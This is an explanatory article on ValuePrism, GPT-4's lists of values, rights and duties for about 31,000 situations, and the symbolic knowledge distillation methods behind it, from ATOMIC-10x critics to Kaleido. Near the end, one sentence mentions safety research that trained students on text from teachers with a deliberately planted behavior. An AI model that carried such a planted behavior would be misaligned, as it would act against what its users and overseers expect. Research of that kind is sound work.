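# Distilling datasets of values, rights and duties from large language models

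## What these datasets contain and why a model writes them

ValuePrism is a dataset that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on each of about 31,000 everyday actions. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released it in 2023. People wrote the short descriptions of the actions as queries to a public demo of an earlier system, and OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 wrote the lists. Paid annotators checked a tenth of the lists. The researchers then used the lists to train Kaleido, a much smaller model that other researchers can download and study.

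*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) prints GPT-4's complete answer to one description, "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital". The answer lists eight considerations, each with an explanation and a label.

| Kind | Consideration | GPT-4's explanation, in brief | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | Safety | High speed raises the risk of an accident for everyone on the road | opposes |
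| Value | Well-being | The wife may need urgent care, and arriving quickly could be crucial | supports |
| Value | Respect for the law | Obeying traffic laws is part of living under common rules | opposes |
| Right | Right to access healthcare | The wife has a right to timely medical attention | supports |
| Right | Right to safety | Other drivers and pedestrians have a right not to be endangered | opposes |
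| Duty | Duty to protect one's family | A spouse must see to the wife's safety and medical care | supports |
| Duty | Duty to obey the law | Citizens must keep to the rules, speed limits included | opposes |
| Duty | Duty to drive responsibly | Drivers must respect the safety of others | opposes |

Three of the eight rows favour the drive and five count against it, but the entry gives no verdict. The tally shouldn't be read as one, because the rows are unweighted and three of the five opposing rows raise the same concern. Safety appears as a value, as a right of other road users and, in substance, as the duty to drive responsibly. GPT-4 also had to guess at the facts because the description doesn't say how ill the wife is, and it hedges its explanation under well-being for that reason.

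The entry is typical in size. An average situation in ValuePrism has 3.15 values, 1.58 rights and 2.31 duties, or about seven considerations in total. A category can be empty, as with "Calling your dad on his birthday", for which GPT-4 listed no rights.

### Values, rights and duties

Sorensen and colleagues took the notions of values, rights and duties from moral philosophy and gave each a working definition. They used the same definitions in their instructions to GPT-4 and to the people who checked its lists.

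A value is one of the "intrinsic goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish", such as happiness or justice. A right is an entitlement or claim that a person has against others or society, usually on moral or legal grounds. Rights can be positive, like a right to education, or negative, like a right not to be harmed. The speeding entry includes both the wife's positive right to medical care and other road users' negative right not to be endangered. A duty is an obligation that a person owes to others or to society. It gives the person a reason to act whether or not they want to, other concerns do not easily override it, and breaking it may justify blame and guilt. On this definition, a driver who does not value traffic law still has a duty to obey it.

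The team initially wanted to divide duties into perfect duties, which are owed to a particular person (a plagiarist wrongs a specific author), and imperfect duties, such as charity to the poor, which are owed to no specific person. GPT-4 labeled every duty it wrote as one or the other, but the team ignored the labels when it assembled the final dataset. The labels were also inconsistent. GPT-4 marked the duty to obey the law as perfect in the speeding entry but marked the duty to uphold the law as imperfect in an entry about robbing someone for food.

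Two further terms, relevance and valence, describe how a consideration connects to a situation. A consideration is relevant if it bears on the situation at all. For "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty is relevant and economic well-being is not. Valence is whether a relevant consideration supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on facts the description leaves out. Honesty opposes the kind lie, and the friend's well-being supports it. In an entry about using a friend's coupon, GPT-4 labeled honesty "either" because the friend may or may not have agreed.

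The idea behind such lists is value pluralism, the view that there are several fundamental values. Monists believe there is only one, and LibreTexts' *Ethical Pluralism* gives the standard examples of happiness for utilitarians and the value of the person for Kantians. A utilitarian would therefore judge the speeding case by whether the drive protects more happiness than it endangers. A pluralist may conclude that the driver's duties to the wife and to strangers on the road can't be measured on a single scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* entry, monism is simpler but may miss some of the complexity of ethical life, while pluralists have to explain how their several values compare. Pluralists need not accept relativism, the claim that no moral system is more correct than another, because they hold that there are rational limits on what can count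 as a moral value, as Weinstock noted in *Moral pluralism* (1998). The philosopher Blum points out that pluralists disagree about how many fundamental values there are and which ones. Sorensen and colleagues say that they take inspiration from pluralism without a hard stance on any of these positions. The value names in ValuePrism are everyday words that GPT-4 generated as fitting, and they are not presented as the fundamental values.

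### Language models, teachers and students

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with fragments of words.) The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where x₁ is the first word, x₂ the second and so on, and the bar means "given". Engineers train the program by running it over a large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, so that the word that really came next receives a higher probability. To produce text, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the end and starts again.

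Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller collection of texts of one kind. If each text describes a situation and then names a value that bears on it, the fine-tuned model will continue a new situation with a plausible value, even though nobody has written a rule for finding one.

Texts for fine-tuning can come from people or from another language model. In the second case, the model that writes the texts is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student. For ValuePrism, the teacher is GPT-4 and the student is Kaleido. Kaleido learned from GPT-4 only through written lists like the one in the table, without access to GPT-4's parameters. Passing on knowledge through readable text in this way is called symbolic knowledge distillation. If GPT-4 left something off a list, Kaleido could not learn it from that list.

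Most of the people involved are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They might read one of GPT-4's lists and mark each item as good or bad. Sorensen and colleagues monitored how long the tasks took and aimed to pay an average of at least $15 to $25 an hour.

### When people wrote the norms

Before ValuePrism, crowdworkers wrote the entries in these datasets as well as checking them. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two confessional Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a corpus of short stories. They asked crowdworkers to write one to five rules of thumb for each situation, as if explaining the basics of acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. The crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

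The rules that apply to a situation can support different judgments of it. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues give four: injuring a person is unacceptable, people should not steal, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is OK. They then fine-tuned language models to write rules of thumb for situations that were not in the training data.

Social Chemistry 101 already recorded moral conflict, but it differs from ValuePrism in two ways. First, its crowdworkers wrote an average of 2.8 rules per situation, compared with GPT-4's seven considerations, though part of the gap comes from instructions that capped each worker at five. Second, 260,000 of its 292,000 rules are unique, which makes it hard to tell whether two situations involve the same concern. The 97,700 values in ValuePrism use only about 4,200 distinct names, so each name appears about 23 times on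 average, and a researcher can look up every situation in which honesty opposes the action. Duties are more specific to each case, with 12,800 distinct names among 71,600 entries.

The next large project, Delphi, turned such rules into verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model was fine-tuned on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. Delphi takes a situation and returns one short answer, such as "it's good" or "it's wrong". It answered "it's okay" both to "throwing a ball" and to "killing a bear to save a child". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on examples outside its training data. It also reports that about 1.5 million of the judgments came from Social Chemistry 101, and that the people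 behind the data were mainly educated, white and American.

That pair shows that a verdict leaves out what is at stake. Little is at stake in throwing a ball, while the other case sets an animal's life against a child's. Numerical labels have the same limitation. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes Delphi's outputs as labelled 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for neutral or discretionary. A zero could in principle mean either that nobody cares or that there are strong reasons on both sides.

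Sorensen and colleagues make a related complaint about AI systems in general. Developers commonly combine people's opinions by majority vote before training, so the resulting model gives something like the average answer. If 60 of 100 annotators would condemn the speeding driver, the training label is simply "wrong", which records neither the 40 dissenting judgments nor anyone's reasons. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) later criticized more broadly most earlier work on making AI systems follow human values for treating people's preferences as monolithic. A list with valences keeps the reasons on both sides, so two people who would decide the speeding case differently can each find their reasons in the same entry, though it does not record how many people would take each side.

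### Two reasons for turning to GPT-4

A list of values, rights and duties is harder to write than a verdict, and the ValuePrism team gives two reasons for using a language model instead of human writers to produce the lists.

The first reason to have a model write the lists is cost. *Value Kaleidoscope* says that listing every value, right and duty that might bear on a situation takes so much thought that hiring crowdworkers to do it at the intended scale would have been prohibitively expensive. The paper gives no estimate, but its other costs allow a rough one. GPT-4 produced the entire dataset for $1,043.80, or a little over three cents per situation. Having three crowdworkers each judge the lists for some 3,000 situations cost $4,680, or about 52 cents per worker per list. Writing a list is harder than judging one, as the paper notes. If it took five times as long, one human-written list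 for each of the 31,000 situations would have cost around $80,000, not including checking. The factor of five is a guess, but even if writing took no longer than judging, the lists would have cost about fifteen times as much as GPT-4's.

The second reason concerns quality, and the evidence for it is thinner. When the researchers wrote lists themselves, they found their own more precise, while GPT-4 often did better at breadth. These are the two standard ways to score a list. Let L be the considerations on it and R the considerations that really bear on the situation. Then

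precision = (items in both L and R) / (items in L)

recall = (items in both L and R) / (items in R)

Someone who lists only safety and the wife's well-being for the speeding case has perfect precision but poor recall. GPT-4's eight items would have higher recall, but might lose a little precision if a reader rejected one.

Precision is easy to estimate, because people can go through a list and reject the bad items. Recall is harder, because it requires a complete R, which nobody has for any situation. The researchers call their impression anecdotal, and the examples they point to are GPT-4's lists, with no human lists for comparison. They also say, again from preliminary exploration, that GPT-4 covers a wider range than average human annotators. This may well be true, since crowdworkers get tired and bored, while a model can easily keep listing considerations.

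Still, a long list can have obvious gaps. Many people would tell the speeding driver to call an ambulance. Elsewhere in ValuePrism, GPT-4 wrote a duty that would cover this, the "Duty to seek alternative solutions", but it is not among the eight in the speeding entry.

The dataset's documentation adds an aim that human-written data could not have served. Besides supplying training data for an open model, the team wanted to find out which values, rights and duties large language models already contain. A consideration that GPT-4 never mentions is therefore both a finding about GPT-4 and a gap in Kaleido's training data. The team did not assume that the lists were correct or representative, and had crowdworkers review a sample. All three reviewers accepted 91% of the items they saw, which is a measure of precision.

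## Symbolic knowledge distillation, step by step

Engineers first used distillation to shrink models. In 2006 Buciluă and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce the predictions of a large group of models, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked with classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes, and trained the student model to match all of the teacher model's probabilities instead of only its top answer. Given a photo of a BMW, a good classifier assigns "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The student can learn from that difference which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

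In one test by Hinton and colleagues, the teacher made 67 errors on a set of handwritten digits and a smaller network made 146. The same small network made 74 once it also had to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they adjusted one number, the network's built-in tendency to answer "3", it misread only 14. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits. A student that receives only written text doesn't get this information, because the text doesn't show the probabilities the teacher gave to words it didn't write.

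Training pushes down a quantity called the cross-entropy:

H(Pt, Ps) = − Σ Pt(y) · log Ps(y), summed over every y in Y

Pt is the teacher's probability distribution, Ps is the student's, y is one possible output and Y is the set of all possible outputs. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign keeps the total from going below zero. The total is high when the student assigns little probability to outputs that the teacher finds likely. Suppose the only outputs are the three valence labels, and the teacher gives 0.7 to "supports", 0.2 to "opposes" and 0.1 to "either". If the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cross-entropy is 0.89, using natural logarithms. The cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

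### Replacing the sum with a sample

The sum has three terms when there are three labels, but with free text Y contains every possible string, and no computer can add up that many terms. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^94 strings of just 20 fragments, and the formula requires the teacher's and the student's probability for each one.

Kim and Rush (2016) faced this problem in machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, and kept one string per input. They used a search procedure to find approximately the teacher's most probable translation of each sentence, then trained the student on it as if a person had written it. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher and lost little quality. But the single best translation accounted for on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English, and 2.3% for Thai and English. Keeping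 the five best would have raised these figures to just 2.8% and 3.8%.

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, drew strings at random from the teacher instead, an option that Kim and Rush had mentioned in a footnote and passed over. The cross-entropy is the same thing as an average:

H(Pt, Ps) = E[ −log Ps(y) ], with y ∼ Pt

E stands for the average, and y ∼ Pt means that the teacher writes y, so that each string turns up as often as the teacher's probabilities dictate. A string with a probability of 0.01 appears in about one draw in a hundred. The draws therefore supply the weights that Pt(y) supplied in the sum. With N strings y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_N, the estimate is

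H(Pt, Ps) ≈ (1/N) · Σ −log Ps(yᵢ)

Only the student's probabilities remain on the right-hand side. Minimizing this expression is ordinary fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote, so it works even when the teacher's probabilities are hidden. West and colleagues could not see the full distribution of their teacher, OpenAI's GPT-3, so they could not use the method of Hinton and colleagues.

The two sides are equal only for a very large sample of unaltered teacher text, and West and colleagues altered it a little. They let GPT-3 choose each word only from the most likely words that together held 90% of the probability, and a penalty discouraged repeated words. Limiting the choice makes the text cleaner, but it removes what the teacher was least likely to write. Even without this limit, a finite sample can miss rare inferences. If a teacher would write a certain inference once in 1,000 tries, ten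 tries have about a 1% chance of including it.

### The loose teacher

West and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to generate only everyday causes and effects, so they steered it with prompts. They call the prompted model on its own the "loose teacher" and write it as PtL(x|p), the probability that the model generates text x after prompt p.

They modelled their corpus on ATOMIC, a collection of if-then knowledge written by crowdworkers. Each entry is a triple of an event, a relation and an inference. In one triple, the event is "X attacks Y", the relation is "can be hindered by" and the inference is "X is restrained". They used seven causal relations, including what X intended, what X needed beforehand and how X feels afterwards.

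The team first used GPT-3 to write events. They picked 100 good events from ATOMIC, put ten of them, chosen at random, into each prompt as a numbered list, and had GPT-3 add the next one. The largest version, Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, produced 165,000 different events this way, compared with 6,200 in the human-written corpus.

Next, the team prompted GPT-3 to generate inferences for each event and relation, with ten examples in each prompt. The prompt for X's needs opened with "What needs to be true for this event to take place?", and GPT-3 had to complete a sentence that began "For this to happen". The results depended heavily on wording, and they improved when the team numbered the examples and used ordinary first names in place of "X". The team generated ten inferences for every event and relation, close to 12 million in total, using a smaller version called Curie because Davinci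 would have cost too much. After removing duplicates and fragments, they had a corpus of 6.46 million triples, which they named ATOMIC-10x.

Generating the triples cost about $6,000, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. West and colleagues conservatively estimate that the 0.6 million comparable human-written triples cost about $40,000, or roughly six cents each.

Three crowdworkers then judged each triple in a sample of 3,000 from ATOMIC-10x and 1,000 from the human corpus. A triple passed even if it was true only sometimes or for some people, which is a fairly low bar. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41, usually described as moderate. Workers accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's triples and 86.8% of the human ones. Because GPT-3's corpus was ten times the size, it still held around 5 million acceptable triples, against half a million in the human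 corpus. Workers accepted about 72% of the triples generated by each of two smaller public models, GPT-J and T5-11B.

### The critic

To close the gap, West and colleagues added a critic, a classifier that predicts whether a person would accept a triple. The combination is the "critical teacher":

Pt(x) ∝ PtL(x|p) · A(x)

A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the text x and 0 if it rejects it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Rejected texts get a probability of zero, and the other probabilities are scaled up by the same factor so that they sum to 1. For example, if the loose teacher gives three inferences probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic rejects the second, the critical teacher gives the other two 0.71 and 0.29. In practice, the team achieved the same effect without computing these probabilities, by letting GPT-3 write and discarding whatever the critic rejected.

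Multiplying by 0 or 1 can remove a text but can never add one. If GPT-3 never writes an inference, its probability is zero before the critic sees anything, and it stays zero however good the inference is. A critic can therefore raise precision, but it leaves recall where it was or lowers it. (The ValuePrism team trained no critic on human judgments.)

Training the critic took only 10,000 human labels. Crowdworkers labeled random triples from ATOMIC-10x, with one person judging each. The team used 8,000 of the labeled triples to train RoBERTa-Large, a language model suited to classification, and kept 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. The version that worked best had already been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The critic outputs a confidence score, so the team could raise the cutoff to get a smaller but higher-quality dataset.

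| Corpus | Triples | Accepted by crowdworkers | Triples left after removing near-duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written ATOMIC | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.56 million |
| ATOMIC-10x, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 4.38 million |
| ATOMIC-10x, filtered | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 3.68 million |
| ATOMIC-10x, filtered | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 3.25 million |
| ATOMIC-10x, filtered | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.33 million |
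| ATOMIC-10x, filtered | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.00 million |

Removing the worst fifth of the generated corpus was enough to raise its acceptance rate above that of the human corpus. The strictest cutoff left a corpus four times the size of the human one, with an acceptance rate almost ten percentage points higher.

Some of the rejected triples were odd, such as an event in which someone has a fire in the bath. Others paired a sensible event with a sensible inference that doesn't fit it: X cannot find his shirt, and as a result X is wearing a shirt. To check whether the critic caught the second kind, the team compared it with cut-down versions. A version that judged the event and the inference only separately scored 87.1 on average precision, a measure of how well it ranked good triples above bad ones. The full critic scored 94.0, and random guessing scored 79.3.

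Critics also improved the triples from weaker teachers. In a smaller experiment, the team trained a separate critic for each source of triples. Every source, including GPT-J, T5-11B and the human writers, reached roughly 90% when its critic kept only the best 30%. Only GPT-3's triples rose well beyond that under harsher filtering.

West and colleagues worried that a critic might keep only safe examples that all resemble each other. To check, they treated inferences for the same event and relation as near-duplicates if too many of their words overlapped, and removed entries until none overlapped that much. Filtering with the critic raised the distinct share of the corpus from 68% to 80%. They call this surprising and suggest that GPT-3 may use stock sentence patterns when its inferences make no sense. This is limited evidence that filtering preserves diversity, because the number of distinct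 triples fell by more than half and the check measures overlap in words, not ideas.

In the same experiment, however, the unfiltered ATOMIC-10x corpus has fewer different answers than the human corpus for two of the seven relations. For how X feels, ATOMIC-10x has only about 2,000 different answers in over a million triples, while the human corpus has 12,000 in 62,000 triples. The gap is smaller for how other people see X, with 8,000 different answers in 884,000 machine-written triples and 11,000 in 113,000 human ones. For the other five relations, GPT-3 produced more different answers than people did, but it also wrote seven to eighteen times as many triples.

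Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *CAR*, found the same lack of variety in ATOMIC-10x. They turned its triples into multiple-choice questions, trained models on them and tested the models on five benchmarks of common sense. The models averaged 63.8% with one architecture and 71.4% with the other, compared with 65.9% and 71.8% for models trained on the much smaller human-written ATOMIC. Changing the critic's cutoff moved the averages by less than one point, and the better architecture did best with no filter. Yet their expert annotators rated 95.7% of a sample from ATOMIC-10x as plausible. Wang and colleagues blame vague answers such as "happy" or "do it", which suit almost any event. Their own setup is part of the problem, because it borrows the wrong options from other triples, and a vague option is often correct for the new question too. Still, a corpus can have a high acceptance rate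 and be of little use for training, since crowdworkers have no reason to reject a bland answer that is true.

### A student that beat its teacher

In the last step, West and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on ATOMIC-10x. They tested it on 1,000 inputs whose events came from the human-written ATOMIC test set. Crowdworkers accepted 45.1% of GPT-2 XL's inferences without any training on triples and 78.4% after training on the unfiltered corpus. They accepted 73.3% of inferences from GPT-3, the teacher model, and 81.5% from a GPT-2 XL trained on the human-written corpus. Filtering the training data raised the student's acceptance rate to 82.9% at a moderate cutoff and 87.5% at the strictest one, above both GPT-3 and the model trained on the human-written corpus.

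The student's win over GPT-3 is smaller than it sounds, for two reasons. West and colleagues generated GPT-3's answers by the same method as the corpus, which suggests that the student beat Curie, not the 175-billion-parameter Davinci. They also left GPT-3 combined with the critic out of the comparison, because the critic may reject every inference for an input and leave no answer. Crowdworkers accepted 96.4% of the corpus triples that passed the strictest filter. Those triples covered different events, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but a filtered GPT-3 is probably more accurate than the student when it answers, and the student's real advantage is that it always does.

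West and colleagues offer guesses about why a student that learns only from GPT-3's text does better than GPT-3, but leave the question to later work. Some of GPT-3's mistakes may drop out when the team turns its output into a corpus and trains GPT-2 on it. The student may also gain from specializing in one kind of knowledge, while GPT-3 covers many kinds.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically in *Transcendence* that a model which imitates its sources exactly can't beat the best of them, because its behavior is an average of theirs, but that lowering its temperature can change this. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities as it writes. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a teacher gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. An exact copy is also right 60% of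 the time, but at a temperature of 0.1 it is right 98% of the time, because the sharpening works like a majority vote over the teacher's attempts. If the teacher gave the wrong answer 60% of the time, the same sharpening would make the copy almost always wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training models on online games between players below a given rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than them, and Zhang and colleagues connect this to a lack of diversity in its data.

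The majority vote helps only if the voters tend to make different errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who each knew part of a made-up body of facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the answers of 100 experts, each right about a fifth of the facts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions. The majority answer may then be the shared misconception.

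The same reasoning applies to a single teacher. Zhang and colleagues proved that a student can outperform one expert whose mistakes are random. But if the teacher makes the same mistake nearly every time, voting among its samples can't remove it. GPT-3's nonsense about shirts is probably random, while its small vocabulary for feelings looks systematic. The distinction also matters for Kaleido, which outperformed GPT-4 in a human evaluation.

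### Weaker teachers and later uses

Several of the same researchers then asked whether the teacher had to be strong. *I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 XL as both teacher and student to write generics, which are general statements such as "birds can fly". Rules on word choice kept the sentences short, a critic trained on about 12,000 labeled statements discarded the false ones, and GPT-2 XL then trained on the statements that remained. The share of valid statements before filtering rose from 45% to 58% and then to 62%. After filtering, crowdworkers judged over 90% valid, compared with 82% for the best GPT-3 version in the comparison.

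The critic accounts for most of that win. GPT-3's 82% is for unfiltered text, and GPT-2 XL's unfiltered text was still 20 points behind. The critic also reflects the outlook of its annotators, crowdworkers from North America who vetted the statements. Bhagavatula and colleagues warn that their corpus best represents what English-speaking Westerners, North Americans in particular, take to be generally true.

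*Impossible Distillation for Paraphrasing and Summarization* (Jung, West and colleagues, 2023) used no task-specific human labels. The team included Taylor Sorensen, lead author of the ValuePrism work. GPT-2 XL can't paraphrase on request, but sentences it writes to continue the same passage often mean nearly the same thing. Jung and colleagues sampled 100 continuations per passage, paired them up, and used existing models and simple rules as critics to filter the pairs. They kept a pair if each sentence implied the other, the wording differed enough, and it didn't repeat another pair. They then trained a student model with 770 million parameters on these pairs, and afterward on its own filtered output. Six crowdworkers rated paraphrases on a three-point scale. The student scored higher than ChatGPT for faithfulness (2.55 to 2.37) but slightly lower for fluency (2.74 to 2.80). Filtering ChatGPT's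 paraphrases with the same critics only slightly improved a student trained on them. The method depends on automatic checks. Software can test whether two sentences imply each other, but there is no comparable off-the-shelf test for whether a duty is relevant to a situation.

*Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) applied symbolic knowledge distillation to step-by-step reasoning. The teacher model writes out the steps that lead to an answer, and the student model learns to do the same.

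By 2026, training students on teacher-written text is routine. Kim and Rush's method is one of the two standard families of distillation in machine translation, according to *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), although generating the teacher's translations can use more computing power than any other step. In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), students learned better from teacher-written text than from real text under one common training objective. (Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word.) In safety research, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used teachers with a deliberately planted behavior to write one response per prompt, then trained students of a different architecture on the responses without first selecting those that showed the behavior. The study used the version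 of each student that showed the behavior about as often as its teacher.

In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores what the student wrote. This normally requires the teacher's probabilities, so it usually can't be used with a model that returns only text, as GPT-3 did for West and colleagues. The student may also remain worse than the teacher. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), students with 1.7 billion parameters still performed much worse than a teacher with 4 billion after plain on-policy distillation. A smaller student outperformed its larger teacher only when training also used information from outside the teacher about whether the student's answers were correct.

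Results for students that learn from text alone are mixed. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares students with 0.6 billion parameters that learned to summarize from different teachers. The student of a teacher that reasons before answering scored 75.1. The student of a same-size teacher that cannot do this scored 56.9, no better than a model with no distillation. The teachers' own scores differed by almost the same amount.

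## How ValuePrism was generated

ValuePrism began as queries to the public web demo of Delphi, a model that returns one-line moral verdicts. Between 2021 and 2023, visitors entered about 1.3 million queries and agreed that researchers could record and use them. Sorensen and colleagues kept about 31,000 of these as situations and had GPT-4 list the considerations that bear on each one.

### Choosing the situations

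The team filtered the queries with Flan-T5, an open language model from Google. They put a few labelled queries in its prompt as examples and had it label the rest (few-shot classification). They dropped a query if Flan-T5 judged that it didn't describe an action or had nothing to do with morality, and used a keyword search to remove anything phrased as a question. They give no error rate for these filters, and some of the situations that passed have little to do with morality, such as "Opening the refrigerator without apologising". The keyword search may also have removed some of the most serious queries, since people who want advice tend to ask questions.

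A disproportionate share of the queries was toxic or sexually explicit, and Flan-T5 labelled these too. The team drew 95% of the final situations from the milder queries and 5% at random from the rest. They included the 5% so that Kaleido would also learn to handle offensive input.

Cutting the explicit material made the wording of the collection more varied. The team measured this with dist-n, the share of n-word sequences that are different from one another:

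dist-n = (number of different n-word sequences) / (number of all n-word sequences)

Suppose a collection held only "stealing bread to feed my family" and "stealing bread to feed my dog". It would contain ten two-word sequences, six of them different, so dist-2 would be 0.6. In the real collection, dist-2 rose from 0.23 to 0.36 and dist-3 from 0.54 to 0.67. Part of that gain may come from a difference in collection size. The ratio falls as a collection grows, because common phrases repeat, and the team doesn't say whether the two collections it compared were the same size.

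The measure also doesn't detect repeated subject matter. Sorensen and colleagues grouped the final situations by similarity and had ChatGPT describe each group. The largest group holds 732 variants of stealing bread to relieve hunger. The next largest are about giving to charity (81), killing or saving mosquitoes (77), killing a bear (68) and the trolley problem (68), in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The bear situations probably come from visitors trying variations of one of Delphi's published examples, killing a bear to save a child.

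Bread theft accounts for 732 of the situations (2.4%), or about 5,000 entries at seven considerations each. The team finds such groups interesting because they contain conflicting values, but ValuePrism's datasheet reports no known redundancies, which is hard to reconcile with this much repetition. The repetition also affects later tests of Kaleido, because the team divided the data into training and test sets by situation, so variants of the same theft almost certainly ended up in both. The test set includes, for example, "stealing bread to save my staving father".

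Apart from the group about bread, the situations vary widely. The ten largest groups cover only about 4% of the situations, and bread accounts for more than half of that. Some situations are ordinary, like talking to a girlfriend while she's watching TV. Others look like attempts to trip up a machine, such as "Killing a potato to save a frog", giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf, or turning loyal knights into eternal servants to save a kingdom. People wrote all of these, but "everyday" doesn't describe the last few well.

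The situations are also very short, at about seven words on average (inferred from the team's counts of word sequences), so they leave out most of what a person would want to know before judging.

### The instructions to GPT-4

Each prompt gave GPT-4 the same instructions, followed by one situation. GPT-4 had to reason about the morality of the situation by breaking it down into relevant values, rights and duties. The instructions call for "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", including opposing ones.

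That wording deliberately lets GPT-4 list any value that somebody might hold, even one it would not otherwise give much weight. But the instructions don't specify whose values to include, mention religions, countries or social groups, or set a target number of items, so both the range of viewpoints and the length of the list depended on GPT-4's defaults.

The prompt then defines values, rights and duties, giving happiness, well-being, justice and freedom as examples of values, and education, healthcare and free speech as examples of positive rights. These examples may have influenced the output a little. The paper prints ten randomly chosen entries, and at least six of them list happiness or well-being among the values. GPT-4 might have produced such common ideas anyway, and only a run without the examples could show whether they had an effect.

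For each consideration, GPT-4 had to write an explanation of one to three sentences and a valence label of "supports", "opposes" or "either". If nothing in a category was relevant, it was to write "N/A". Without this option, it would have had to invent something to fill the category.

The instructions end with a blank template for the answer and include no worked examples. West and colleagues had put ten examples into each prompt for GPT-3, which needed a pattern to continue, whereas GPT-4 could follow a description. Leaving out examples also kept GPT-4 from copying the contents of a sample list.

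The template has GPT-4 write the name first, then the explanation, then the label. GPT-4 therefore chooses "Safety" before it has written any reason why safety matters, and the explanation has to justify that choice. Sorensen and colleagues accordingly describe the explanation as post-hoc. The label comes last, so the explanation can influence it.

The three headings also encourage repetition, since a single concern can qualify under each of them, as safety did in the speeding entry.

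The "either" label covers two different cases. GPT-4 chose it for the friend's coupon because the situation doesn't say whether the friend gave permission. Financial security also gets "either" in an entry about declaring one's full income to the tax agency. Paying tax costs money now but avoids fines later, so financial security is a reason both for and against declaring it. Anyone who uses the label to find situations that need more detail will also pick up entries like this one, where no fact is missing.

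The team ignored GPT-4's labels for perfect and imperfect duties, but the distinction survived in its explanations. The team instructed GPT-4 to keep the two words out of them, yet it used them in two of the ten printed entries, such as "we have a perfect duty not to steal from others". Kaleido, which was trained on such explanations, also used the terms. For "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", it wrote that a driver has a perfect duty to follow traffic laws.

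GPT-4 wrote only one list per situation, so it probably missed many considerations that it generates only occasionally. Ten lists per situation would have included more of them, but would have cost around $10,400 and left the team with many duplicates to merge.

### What GPT-4 returned

GPT-4 wrote the lists between May and July 2023. The team used pattern-matching rules to extract the names, explanations and labels from the raw text, which they also kept. This produced about 218,300 considerations.

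| Kind | Entries | Different names | Entries per name | Average per situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 23 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 11 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 6 | 2.31 |

Generating ValuePrism cost $1,043.80 in total, or about half a cent per consideration. West and colleagues had paid about a tenth of a cent for each commonsense inference they generated with GPT-3, but those were short phrases, and each item in ValuePrism comes with an explanation and a label.

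The counts of different names overstate the variety, because each wording counts separately. "Right to Property", "Property Rights" and "Property" each appear as a right, and the duties include "Duty to tell the truth", "Duty to be truthful", "Duty to be honest" and "Duty of honesty". When Sorensen and colleagues grouped the considerations by similarity, one group held 81 entries about the right to property and another held 158 about ensuring safety. A researcher who wants to find every situation in which property counts against an action has to merge the different names for it first. The problem is worst for duties, which have the most case-specific names.

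The team also counted which considerations appear together. Human life often appears with utilitarianism because of the trolley cases, and child well-being with discipline because of situations about spanking. Some common pairs, such as deterrence and rehabilitation, represent opposing viewpoints.

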